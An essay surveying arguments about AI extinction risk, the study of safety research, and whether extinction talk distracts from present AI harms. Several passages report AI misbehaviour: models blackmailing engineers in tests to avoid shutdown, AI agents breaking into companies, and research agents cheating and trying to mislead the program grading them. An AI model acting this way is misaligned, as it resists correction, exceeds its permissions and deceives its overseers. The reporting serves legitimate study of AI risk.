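Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thinks engineers make a technology safe as they build it. In 2024 he compared calls to control superintelligence to demanding safe transatlantic jets in 1925, before anyone knew how to build them. He proposes AI designs with built-in guardrails that constrain everything the system does. Airliners did become extremely safe, partly because investigators could study each crash. The same process would work for AI if its early failures were small, but not if people couldn't recover from the first serious one.

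Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument about policy. They write that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have thought about life in an industrial society, but that trying to predict electricity or computers would have been futile. Paul Ohm, who reviewed their work for Jotwell in June 2026, reads this to mean that measures against superintelligence adopted now would aim at the wrong targets. He adds that they object only to the more aggressive safety laws, not to laws about harms from present systems or the more powerful ones expected soon. Their argument depends on rejecting a fast takeoff, because a sudden jump in AI progress would leave no time to learn more about the danger and then prepare.

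### What today's models have changed

In 2012, researchers could learn little about superintelligence from the bad behaviour of existing AI systems. Now they have plenty of failures to examine. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier tests in which models from across the industry sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Real cases include the four break-ins by Anthropic's models. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed some transcripts. The fourth, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026, was found only in a later check. Finding failures is therefore a practical problem in its own right, and researchers can tell whether they are getting better at it.

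Karnofsky's predictions have a mixed record. Companies now sell AI agents that browse, write code and spend money, so advanced AI has not remained a tool in his sense. But developers train these agents on examples and feedback rather than writing down a goal for them to maximise, so he was right to doubt that a theory of how to choose such a goal would be much use. In October 2025 he co-wrote *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which rated the risk that misaligned actions by Anthropic's own models would contribute to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". The report is consistent with his earlier objection to theory without experiments, because it assessed systems that people could test.

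The complaint that there was nothing to study no longer holds, because researchers can study today's models, but they may be studying the wrong thing. Much of the present work should carry over if the first dangerous systems are descendants of current language models, but less of it will if they have a very different design, as LeCun expects of human-level AI.

### The case that the problem is too hard

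The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues in his 2024 book, *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*, that nobody has shown that people could control a superintelligence, and that there are good reasons to think they couldn't. People would have to be as intelligent as the system to predict everything it would do, and they couldn't fully verify software that keeps learning and changing. The system would also have to stay safe indefinitely. If it made a billion decisions, each with an independent one-in-a-billion chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 63 per cent.

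This is a strong argument against promises of perfect safety, but a much weaker one against trying to reduce the risk. In the same example, research that made each decision a hundred times safer would cut the total chance of disaster to about 1 per cent. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, accepts that no finite set of tests can fully establish the safety of a general-purpose system, because it could face an effectively unlimited range of inputs. Navaie compares safety research with clinical trials, which can't cover every patient but still make claims about medicines more reliable.

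MIRI worked on the technical problem for longer than almost anyone, and it has largely given up hope of solving it in time. In January 2024 it announced that alignment research, including its own, was moving too slowly, and that it would put policy and public communication first. It now argues for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. In terms of the formula, MIRI thinks another year of technical research would remove almost none of the risk, but that persuading governments to stop might remove a lot. AI can therefore be a high priority even for people who are pessimistic about research, but that depends on whether a halt is achievable, which critics such as Persuasion doubt.

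### Safer, or only more capable?

Safety research reduces the risk only if it makes models safer than they would have become anyway. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked whether common safety benchmarks could distinguish such gains from general improvements in capability. They gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score that combined its results on twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning, then compared the models' ranking by this score with their ranking on each safety benchmark. In the table below, 100 per cent would mean the rankings match exactly, and a negative figure means more capable models tended to do worse on safety.

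| Benchmark | What a good score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises what is morally acceptable | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoids stereotypes when the facts are missing | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves ethically in text adventure games | −49.9% |
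| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

Scores on ETHICS and TruthfulQA were correlated with general capability about as strongly as scores on the maths sections of the two main American college admission tests are with each other (81.5 per cent). A company could train a larger model, get higher scores on the two benchmarks and present the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

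If a problem shrinks whenever models improve, extra research on it removes little risk, even if the problem looks worrying today. Research can add more when the problem persists or gets worse, as sycophancy did. The results are also relevant to Thorstad's argument that language models understand instructions and morality too well to pursue catastrophic goals. The more capable models in this study were better at recognising wrongdoing but also more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear.

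These models are now very old, so the correlations may have changed. A correlation across models also can't show whether a particular safety technique works on a given model; testing that requires an experiment.

### Ten failures, and researchers that never sleep

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) ran such an experiment in August, using AI to do the research. They chose ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy, power-seeking and obeying harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents read earlier research, proposed ways of training a small open model, tried each one for about half an hour on a single chip, and shared the results. They weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model.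 Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly lowered the model's scores in maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

They measured success by how much of the gap to a perfect score a method closed. A model that improved from 60 to 90 per cent, for example, would close three-quarters of the gap. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents had to improve on all of them, because a lack of progress on any one reduced the combined score to zero. Every method for a given failure started from the same model, so the gains could not come from building a larger one.

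According to Anthropic, where some of the team work, the agents' methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and for almost every failure they improved behaviour in simulated conversations designed to provoke that failure.

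To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues asked 28 safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the failures, giving each up to eight hours. The best automated method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of about six hours. But the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck played some part. The size of the agents' lead also depends on whether they are compared with the average human proposal or the best one. On deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the human proposals closed 20 per cent on average, but Anthropic reports that the agents' best method was only 20 per cent better than the best human one.

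A monitoring system caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of getting a better score by chance. In eight, an agent tried to mislead the program that approved its methods. None of the methods reported in the study came from cheating. However, the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and a system that tried harder might be more difficult to catch.

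In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 closed 65 per cent of the gap within about 60 hours, compared with 72 per cent for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released after its full safety training. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Sonnet 5 was working to improve results on the same test that produced these figures, and Anthropic's full training also has to deal with many problems besides these ten.

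### The failures that nobody can score

The August study is good evidence that alignment research can make measurable progress. It also suggests that some of the work is becoming very cheap, since an automated researcher cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers earned $150. If that holds more widely, each dollar will remove a larger share of the risk from failures that people already know how to measure.

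But the failures most likely to cause a catastrophe may be among the hardest to measure. For example, a system that behaves well because it recognises that it is being tested would get an excellent score. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to research whose quality is hard to judge, and that agents have no benchmarks to improve on for new or very rare failures. They also didn't check whether the improvements last through extensive later training on other tasks.

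Some researchers hope that each generation of AI will help to align the next. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that this could fail even if no system sabotages the work. Much alignment research deals with vague questions whose answers are hard to check, so results could look convincing yet contain serious errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. Developers would then be confident in a system that wasn't safe. If each of ten generations had an independent 5 per cent chance of such an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 40 per cent.

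Outside checks could catch some of these errors. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, audit or external test of its main claim, though the sample is tiny and only one person classified the papers. Anthropic, however, did publish an outside review by METR alongside the 2025 risk report that Karnofsky helped to write.

### Why a higher risk need not make the work more valuable

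According to the formula, if the stakes and tractability stay the same, doubling the probability of a catastrophe doubles the value of working on it. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, shows that this relationship can fail for existential risks, because the probability also affects the stakes. A species that faces a high risk of extinction in every century probably doesn't have a long future to lose.

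His simplest model, which comes from Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, gives each century that humanity survives the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*. Let V be the expected value of the whole future. With probability 1 − r humanity survives this century, gains *v*, and then faces the same prospects again:

V = (1 − r) × (v + V), which gives V = v × (1 − r) ÷ r

Surviving this century is therefore worth v + V, which simplifies to v ÷ r. Now suppose some work reduces this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from r to (1 − f) × r, and has no effect on later centuries. The chance of survival rises by f × r, so the work is worth:

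(f × r) × (v ÷ r) = f × v

The risk cancels out. This is what happens when work removes a tenth of this century's risk:

| Risk per century | Rise in the chance of survival | Value of surviving | Value of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 percentage points | 5 centuries | 0.1 century |
| 2% | 0.2 points | 50 centuries | 0.1 century |
| 0.2% | 0.02 points | 500 centuries | 0.1 century |

If the work instead removes a fixed number of percentage points, it is less valuable when the risk is higher. Cutting the risk by one point is worth half a century when the risk is 2 per cent, but a twentieth of a century when it is 20 per cent.

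A tenth of a century is still very valuable, since it means ten years of life for everyone on Earth. Even removing a millionth of this century's risk would be worth about 800,000 years of life in a world of eight billion people. Thorstad is arguing against the much stronger claim, associated with Bostrom and Ord, that reducing existential risk is astronomically more valuable than fighting poverty or disease. If he is right, work on AI risk has to be weighed against other good causes in the usual way, and its tractability matters a great deal.

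He considers several ways to rescue the stronger claim. One is that the future might get better, for instance because later centuries have larger and happier populations. *High risk, low reward*, his later version of the argument, includes a case where the value of a century grows in proportion to the square of its number. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth almost 50,000 times the present century if the risk is 0.2 per cent, but only 4.5 times if it is 20 per cent. Work with lasting effects would also be worth more, but cutting a 20 per cent risk by a tenth in every future century is worth only five-ninths of the present century.

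Pessimism may also weaken people's motivation to reduce the risk. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) models how people weigh the present against the future, and finds that a greater risk of extinction makes them more impatient and so less willing to invest in preventing it. This result about incentives is separate from Thorstad's, which is about how much good the work would do.

### If the danger is temporary

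The best reply to Thorstad, and the one he takes most seriously, is that the risk may be high only for a limited period. Carl Sagan described a time of perils in which a civilisation has the power to destroy itself but has not yet learned to control that power. If humanity gets through it, the future may be very long. *High risk, low reward* works out the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk when the risk is 20 per cent a century during the time of perils and then falls:

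| Later risk per century | Perils last 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 centuries | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 centuries | 8.3 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 centuries | 82 | 3 |

The work is enormously valuable if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is tiny. If either condition fails, its value soon falls back towards that of a tenth of a century. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* extends the model to more complicated patterns of risk and to work whose effects last for different lengths of time.

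Thorstad doubts that both conditions hold. Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued that as societies get richer, they value extra consumption less and survival more, so they should eventually spend enough on safety to drive the risk towards zero. Thorstad replies that new technology is a bigger source of danger than consumption, and that countries tend to underspend on safety because most of the benefit goes to others. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a machine that can push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it.

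But he sets aside the possibility that AI itself will end the time of perils. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to his work, argues that humanity faces the danger from superintelligence at most once, rather than every century, and that if people survive the transition, a benevolent superintelligence might remove the other risks too.

If the danger lasts for a single century and then falls to a constant later level, removing a fraction f of this century's risk is worth:

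f × v × (risk now ÷ later risk)

In this case, doubling the present risk doubles the value of the work, as the original formula suggested. With a risk of 20 per cent this century and 0.1 per cent in each later century, removing a tenth of the present risk is worth 20 centuries. But the later risk includes every danger, not only AI. If engineered pandemics alone kept the risk in each later century at Ord's figure of 1 in 30, the same work would be worth only 0.6 of a century.

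The best answer to Thorstad therefore comes from people who expect a superintelligence powerful enough to end the other dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly and need constant supervision, like other technologies. If they are right, the danger from AI probably won't end with a single transition, and Thorstad's simple model is closer to the truth.

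## Does talk of extinction draw attention away from present harms?

Work on AI risk competes for money and attention with other good causes, and some critics think it competes most directly with efforts to stop the harm that AI already does. James O'Sullivan gives several examples in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay for Noema magazine. Handheld devices in Amazon's warehouses calculate each worker's route and monitor bathroom breaks. Hundreds of thousands of people, most of them in poorer countries, spend their days looking at violence and abuse so that AI systems can learn to filter it. Neither problem requires superintelligence, and O'Sullivan thinks talk of superintelligence pushes both into the background.

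The journal *Nature* made a similar complaint in a June 2023 editorial, a few weeks after the one-sentence statement on extinction. The AI Now Institute's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* reprints the editorial's two reasons. The first is that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race for it, which brings AI companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. The second is that the image lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation and leaves other people out. The editorial ended by calling for action on "actual risks", and *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes that passage.

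*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reports that Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher and one of the industry's best-known critics, regards the extinction narrative as a diversion tactic used by the same people who invest heavily in AI companies.

Talk of extinction might change what the public worries about, what journalists cover, or where money and lawmakers' time go, and any of these could change without the others. Newspapers could stop writing about biased software while people still worried about it, and a foundation could move its grants without any change in public opinion or press coverage.

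Critics give different explanations of how talk of extinction could draw attention away from present harms. BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) describes a contrast effect, in which misinformation and privacy violations look inconsequential beside the end of humanity. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023) argues that people and institutions have limited attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it. Researchers should be able to detect a contrast effect by asking people how serious present harms are, whereas competition for limited attention could change what newspapers put on the front page or what parliaments schedule for debate without changing anyone's opinion.

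Proof that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms would not show that the attention was wasted. *Nature and the machines*, another reply to the editorial, criticizes the journal for failing to consider the consequences of being wrong. Taking some attention from other problems is reasonable if AI has a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone, but even a small shift is a mistake if the chance is one in a billion. People who call talk of extinction a distraction have usually already decided that the risk is very small.

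### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how such narratives affect public worries. The two political scientists ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, none of whom took part more than once. The experiments included 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

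Some participants read five headlines about existential threats from AI, each with a short introduction. Others read five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in style would not affect the results.

Participants then rated statements about AI's risks and benefits. In February, they rated how likely AI was to cause each problem or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi later suspected that this question mixed up likelihood and impact, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. The June experiment used all three questions.

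The table below shows how the extinction headlines changed the average ratings. An asterisk marks a result that remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of predictions. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 predictions in advance, so at the usual threshold three or four would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

| Question | February | May | June |
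|---|---|---|---|
| Can AI cause existential harm? (1 to 5) | +0.28* | not asked | +0.25* |
| Can AI cause immediate harm? (1 to 5) | +0.18* | not asked | +0.12 |
| How likely is immediate harm? (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| How great would its impact be? (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Reading about extinction made people more inclined to think AI could cause it. In February, it also made them slightly more inclined to think AI could cause immediate harm. In June, participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones and AI as more capable of causing them, but rated the impact of the two about equally.

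The fall of 0.42 points in May is the only sign of distraction. Its corrected p-value was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The fall is also consistent with a contrast effect, since people rated present harms as less serious but not as less likely. But the larger June experiment found a small rise. A rough calculation from its published figures suggests that a true fall of more than about 0.2 points would be hard to reconcile with that result. All the June participants were American, so there might still be an effect in Britain, though nothing else in the results suggests one.

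### From five headlines to years of coverage

These experiments are good evidence against a simple contrast effect, but weaker evidence about competition for scarce attention. People can give every problem the highest rating, while an editor has to choose what goes on the front page. A better test would make participants choose too, for example by dividing a fixed budget among several harms. Hoes and Gilardi did ask participants for some rankings, but their article concentrates on the ratings.

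The control group in the experiments read nothing, so the comparison in the table shows the effect of reading extinction stories in addition to other news. Newspaper readers often see a story about extinction in place of another story, and the comparison doesn't show what they lose if they never read about, for example, the Amazon warehouse.

The participants had also lived through the coverage of 2023. If months of it had already made them care less about biased software, five more headlines would not reveal the change. Ratings from people who take online surveys also cannot show how ministers, editors or the heads of foundations respond to years of warnings from colleagues. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reaches much the same view, treating the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but not as an answer to questions about institutions'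 agendas, funding or choice of experts.

Arvind Narayanan used to make the distraction argument. In 2025 he welcomed Hoes and Gilardi's article and said he had been wrong, though he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He also doesn't think campaign groups that influence policy have been distracted. He thinks safety and ethics groups have often benefited from each other's work, despite being generally unwilling to cooperate. He remains a leading critic of the case for AI catastrophe, so his change of mind shows that people can reject the distraction claim without accepting predictions of catastrophe.

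### What worries the public

Surveys consistently find that Americans are more concerned than excited about AI, according to the review in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*. But many say they are equally concerned and excited when given that option. Respondents worry about losing jobs and about threats to humanity's existence.

The Forecasting Research Institute found that the public's estimates depend heavily on the form of the question, so it is hard to tell from such surveys how much people fear extinction. Comparisons between risks on the same scale, such as those in the Zurich experiments, are more informative. They suggest that most people take extinction seriously when asked about it but consider nearer problems more likely.

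In *From catastrophic to concrete*, the think tank CFG and two other organisations use similar evidence to advise people who want stronger rules for AI. They argue that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public engagement because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate how quickly something grows when it keeps doubling, and can't connect extinction to their own lives as they can a lost job. Concern rises when campaigners talk about nearer harms such as disruption to jobs.

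If CFG is right, campaigners worried about extinction have a reason to talk more about present harms, which is the opposite of what the distraction claim implies. But campaigners who win support by talking about jobs could find that the public wants retraining or unemployment benefits instead of a law that would make dangerous AI systems safer.

CFG's judgement about engagement may also need revision after September 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Coxon's post about his resignation had more than 150 million views within two days. Views are a poor measure of engagement because they count how often a post appeared on a screen, not whether anyone changed their mind or wrote to a politician. They do show that a warning about extinction can reach a very large audience, at least briefly.

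### Did attention move after 2023?

Warnings of extinction suddenly became prominent in the spring of 2023, which allows a rough test of whether they draw attention away from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues cite an analysis from later that year by Grunewald, who looked for signs of this effect in government policy, Google searches, Twitter followers, grants, and the history of environmental campaigning.

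The searches covered five critics who focus on present harms, including Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender, and five organisations that work on those harms. Most attracted at least as much interest after the wave of warnings as before. Several critics, including Bender and Narayanan, also gained Twitter followers unusually quickly around that time.

Grunewald then used a statistical model to separate interest in extinction from interest in AI generally. Most of the effects were indistinguishable from zero, with a few exceptions in both directions. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of their usual variation), searches about copyright fell by about 0.3 standard deviations, and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by the same amount.

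Grunewald accepts that each piece of evidence is weak. The model assumes that only general interest in AI drives both interest in extinction and interest in present harms, but a congressional hearing or a new chatbot could easily drive both too. Interest in present harms can also rise while its share of attention falls. If searches for "AI ethics" rose by half while interest in AI tripled, ethics would have half its former share.

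Searches for critics' names are a doubtful measure of attention to the problems those critics study. Journalists covering a warning about extinction often want someone to dispute it, and a reader who then looks up Bender may learn about the dispute but nothing about the workers who label data for AI companies. To test the claim about the press, researchers would need to count articles. They could compare the share of newspapers' AI stories that covered surveillance, bias and working conditions before and after each wave of warnings.

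Talk of extinction from AI has come in at least two waves. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse* says that after the first, people moved on and began using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* also describes policymakers moving away from existential risk at the 2025 Paris summit, and welcomes the change because it argues that most effort should go to more urgent problems. If talk of extinction had been crowding out present harms, coverage of those harms should have grown when it subsided. The Centre's account suggests that much of the attention went to ordinary uses of AI instead, but this is an impression and not based on a count of coverage.

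By September 2026 extinction was back in the news. Stories about it may now compete with stories about AI agents that break into companies, but these break-ins are both a present harm and part of the argument that AI could cause extinction. A newspaper can cover both subjects in a report on one break-in, though it still has to decide how to explain what happened. An opinion piece in ITWeb objects to saying that an AI system has "gone rogue", because people gave the system its permissions and failed to supervise it. That warning about blame is fair, and many break-ins do depend on excessive permissions, but investigators also need to know why a system used those permissions in ways its owners didn't want.

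### A story that suits the companies

O'Sullivan and others also argue that the framing serves the companies building AI. A company that says its product might end the world implies that the product is immensely powerful. O'Sullivan thinks this helps explain why investors accept enormous valuations for companies that have yet to show consistent profits. If a company is building humanity's last invention, he writes, "perhaps normal business metrics become irrelevant."

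The framing may also give executives authority. In O'Sullivan's account, they present themselves as humanity's reluctant guardians, who need vast capital and little regulation. They justify moving quickly by pointing to less careful rivals, so that "speed becomes safety". Their safety teams give them moral cover, because ordinary regulation looks trivial beside research on preventing extinction. The Conversation's *No, AI probably won't kill us all* earlier suggested that established companies could benefit from fear because competitors can copy their technology.

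Prospect focuses more on who counts as an expert. It argues that the industry has set the terms of the debate, and that AI's promoters and those who fear it both describe it as immensely powerful. Bender told the magazine that society needs "many different kinds of expertise" to counter the power of technology companies. She complains that journalists treat industry figures as authorities but ignore critics or present them only as sceptics.

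Some of this criticism is about ideology. O'Sullivan traces the idea of superintelligence from Cold War strategists to online "rationalists", who tried to reason about future AI from first principles, and then to effective altruism. He accepts that this abstract reasoning clarified some questions about control, but thinks it had little connection with real AI systems. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres group these movements with others under the name TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that the TESCREAL movements have roots in twentieth-century eugenics and that their vision of a technological utopia motivates the race to build AGI.

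El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, dismisses extinction risk as ideology and argues that talk of it diverts money and policy attention, lets dominant companies escape antitrust and privacy rules, and leads the public to accept present harms as necessary to avoid an apocalypse. He calls these consequences observable but doesn't measure how much money or attention has moved. He also relies heavily on the absence of evidence that AI can improve itself or pursue goals nobody intended. He wrote in November 2025, before METR concluded that AI had probably helped Anthropic improve its models about twice as fast, and before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. These events don't show that extinction is likely, but they make it harder to dismiss the subject as ideology.

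### How well the charge holds up

AI companies have probably gained something from talk of extinction. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the 2023 statement, which listed AI alongside nuclear war. But Swoboda and colleagues doubt that such talk caused the investment boom. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. They add that executives in many industries have long dominated policy discussions because they are rich and powerful, and that they have usually played down the risks.

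Talk of extinction that impresses investors can also give legislators a reason to ban AI companies' products. In September 2026 the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI. According to UnHerd (2026), he justified it by claiming that the heads of AI companies themselves put the chance of AI ending all human life at 10 to 25 per cent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explains that inside a laboratory, 10 per cent may be shorthand for great uncertainty, but most other people hear it as they would a warning from Boeing's head of safety that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe.

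If the warnings were mainly marketing, we would also expect companies to welcome employees who repeated them. But Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2024 complaint in which whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's restrictive agreements kept staff from alerting regulators to safety risks. Coxon's post also does not read like marketing, since it accuses both OpenAI and Anthropic of acting irresponsibly.

Companies also have interests on the other side of the argument. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, argued that present problems deserved full attention and dismissed more speculative predictions. Meta was giving away models that other people could modify, so it stood to lose from strict controls on powerful AI. If a company's interest were enough to discredit a claim, it would discredit Clegg's distraction argument as well as Anthropic's warnings. Readers would also have to discount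 Swoboda and colleagues, because co-author Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development.

A speaker's self-interest is a good reason to give less weight to claims that nobody else can check. An executive who reports alarming results from a secret model might be exaggerating, and outsiders should ask for access before believing the report. But self-interest doesn't determine whether a published argument is sound. A drug company benefits when people fear a disease, and the disease may still be deadly. Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to talk more freely about the dangers of AI, makes many of the same claims as executives who stand to profit from AI.

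The history of the idea is also inconclusive. By O'Sullivan's own account, people were developing theories of superintelligence decades before OpenAI existed, so nobody invented them to sell chatbots, though companies may have adopted and amplified them because they were useful. People also don't have to be longtermists to worry about extinction, since it would kill everyone now alive.

The complaint about expertise withstands these objections best because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Someone who trains language models knows a lot about what they can do, but may know little about how a power company restores supply after an attack or how a health service contains an epidemic. Judging whether a very capable system could cause a catastrophe requires both kinds of knowledge. Reporters could ask an AI researcher how a model behaved in its tests, then ask a grid engineer or an epidemiologist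 what would happen if someone released it.

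## What has the framing changed in research and its funding?

A reporter can ask a grid engineer or an epidemiologist about AI only if that person has had the time and money to study it. Foundations, governments and companies decide years in advance which research to fund, and their view of the danger influences the choice. A funder who sees AI mainly as a possible cause of extinction is more likely to support tests for deception in advanced models than a study of how warehouse software treats workers. The effects last because the researchers who get the money go on to train students, review papers and advise other donors.

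### Which work counts as safety research

The simplest definition of AI safety research is research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) find this definition appealing but argue that it conflicts with how people in the field talk about their work. For example, a study of why a hospital's software misses more heart attacks in women than in men would count as AI safety research under this definition, but many researchers would call it AI ethics. In practice, AI safety research is mainly about failures of advanced systems, and AI ethics research is mainly about the social harms of systems already in use.

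In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) see three drawbacks in tying AI safety to human extinction. Researchers who care about safety for other reasons may feel excluded, the public may think the field deals only with extinction, and people who doubt that AI will kill everyone may resist safety measures in general.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh surveyed published safety research by searching two large academic indexes for AI papers with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align" in their titles, abstracts or keywords. They found 2,666 papers this way and another 117 by following up papers related to 11 influential works. After screening, they kept 383 and sorted them into eight types of risk. The most common was noise and outliers, such as an image classifier that makes mistakes because its training data contains wrong labels. The rarest was undesirable behaviour, which includes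 systems that tamper with their own rewards or resist correction. The few papers on existential risk belong to this type.

The review is good evidence that a great deal of safety research doesn't depend on predictions of extinction, but weaker evidence about the balance of the field today. Its search terms included "robust", a common word in machine learning, so the results favoured work on ordinary reliability, although Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh excluded papers that gave no safety motive. They also left out most preprints and all forum posts, where researchers worried about extinction publish much of their work, and their search ended on 1 November 2023.

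Expecting a catastrophe also changes what counts as a good result. Navaie argues that most AI researchers aim for good average performance, while researchers trying to prevent a catastrophe have to look for the worst case. A success rate of 99.9 per cent would be excellent in most of AI, but a system that made a million decisions a day would still fail a thousand times. Designers of commercial aircraft aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Navaie offers the aircraft target only as an analogy, because AI has no comparable record of failures from which to calculate one.

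Researchers' methods may not yet match this aim. In Navaie's pilot study of ten alignment papers, nine discussed the limits of their results, but only four reported worst-case results or tests against a deliberate attacker.

### How a community formed around the danger

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues illustrate how people come to work on these problems by imagining a computer science student. The student reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* with a student group, follows debates on web forums, decides to reduce risks from AI, and takes a job at a company that builds language models. The student later realises that the same community increasingly influences how companies, journalists and governments think about AI. Ahmed and colleagues say many real careers look much like this.

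"Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety" identifies four activities that sustain the AI safety community: online forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. These reinforce one another. For example, a forecast that superintelligence is near gives a student a reason to change career, an adviser suggests where to apply, and a prize pays for a first attempt at a problem defined in earlier papers.

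Much of this now happens through organised programmes. In *AI safety fieldbuilding*, 80,000 Hours, itself one of the main career advisers in the field, lists research fellowships, career guidance, university groups, workshops and shared offices. *The case for AI safety capacity building work* describes a 2023 survey by a large funder, Coefficient Giving, which asked people to name the four most important influences on their careers. Sixty per cent named at least one programme or organisation that the funder's field-building team was supporting. University groups were named most often, by 25 per cent, followed by 80,000 Hours, by 20 per cent.

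The 60 per cent figure is fairly strong evidence that funders have influenced who works on AI risk, because the survey did not prompt respondents with a list and they could also name influences such as a partner or their own curiosity. It doesn't show how many extra people funders brought in, since the respondents might have entered the field anyway. A funder also has an interest in finding that its grants matter.

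Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk avoided academia's problems by building their own institutions, but may have lost some of academia's strengths. A forum post can reach the whole field in a day, while journal publication may take months, but a journal editor is more likely to send the work to someone who doesn't share the author's assumptions.

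This history makes agreement among safety researchers weaker evidence than it might seem. If a hundred people joined the field because they already believed AI might cause extinction, their shared belief is not a hundred independent judgements. The same history may help explain why so many of the experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament had attended effective altruist meetups. But AI ethics has its own conferences, mentors and funders, and people who join that field may also agree with one another before they start. In both fields, the arguments have to be judged separately from how people came to accept them.

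### Who writes papers with whom

The two communities seldom work together, according to Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve AI conferences held between 2020 and 2025. To find the relevant ones, they drew up lists of 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then had a language model check every paper that matched at least one term. This left 6,442 papers:

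| Terms the paper matched | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Safety only | 2,874 | 44.6% |
| Ethics only | 2,959 | 45.9% |
| Both | 609 | 9.5% |

Roytburg and Miller then looked at who had written papers together, leaving out anyone with only one paper. They found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between two safety researchers or two ethics researchers. If the same people had chosen co-authors without regard to field, the figure would have been about 50 per cent.

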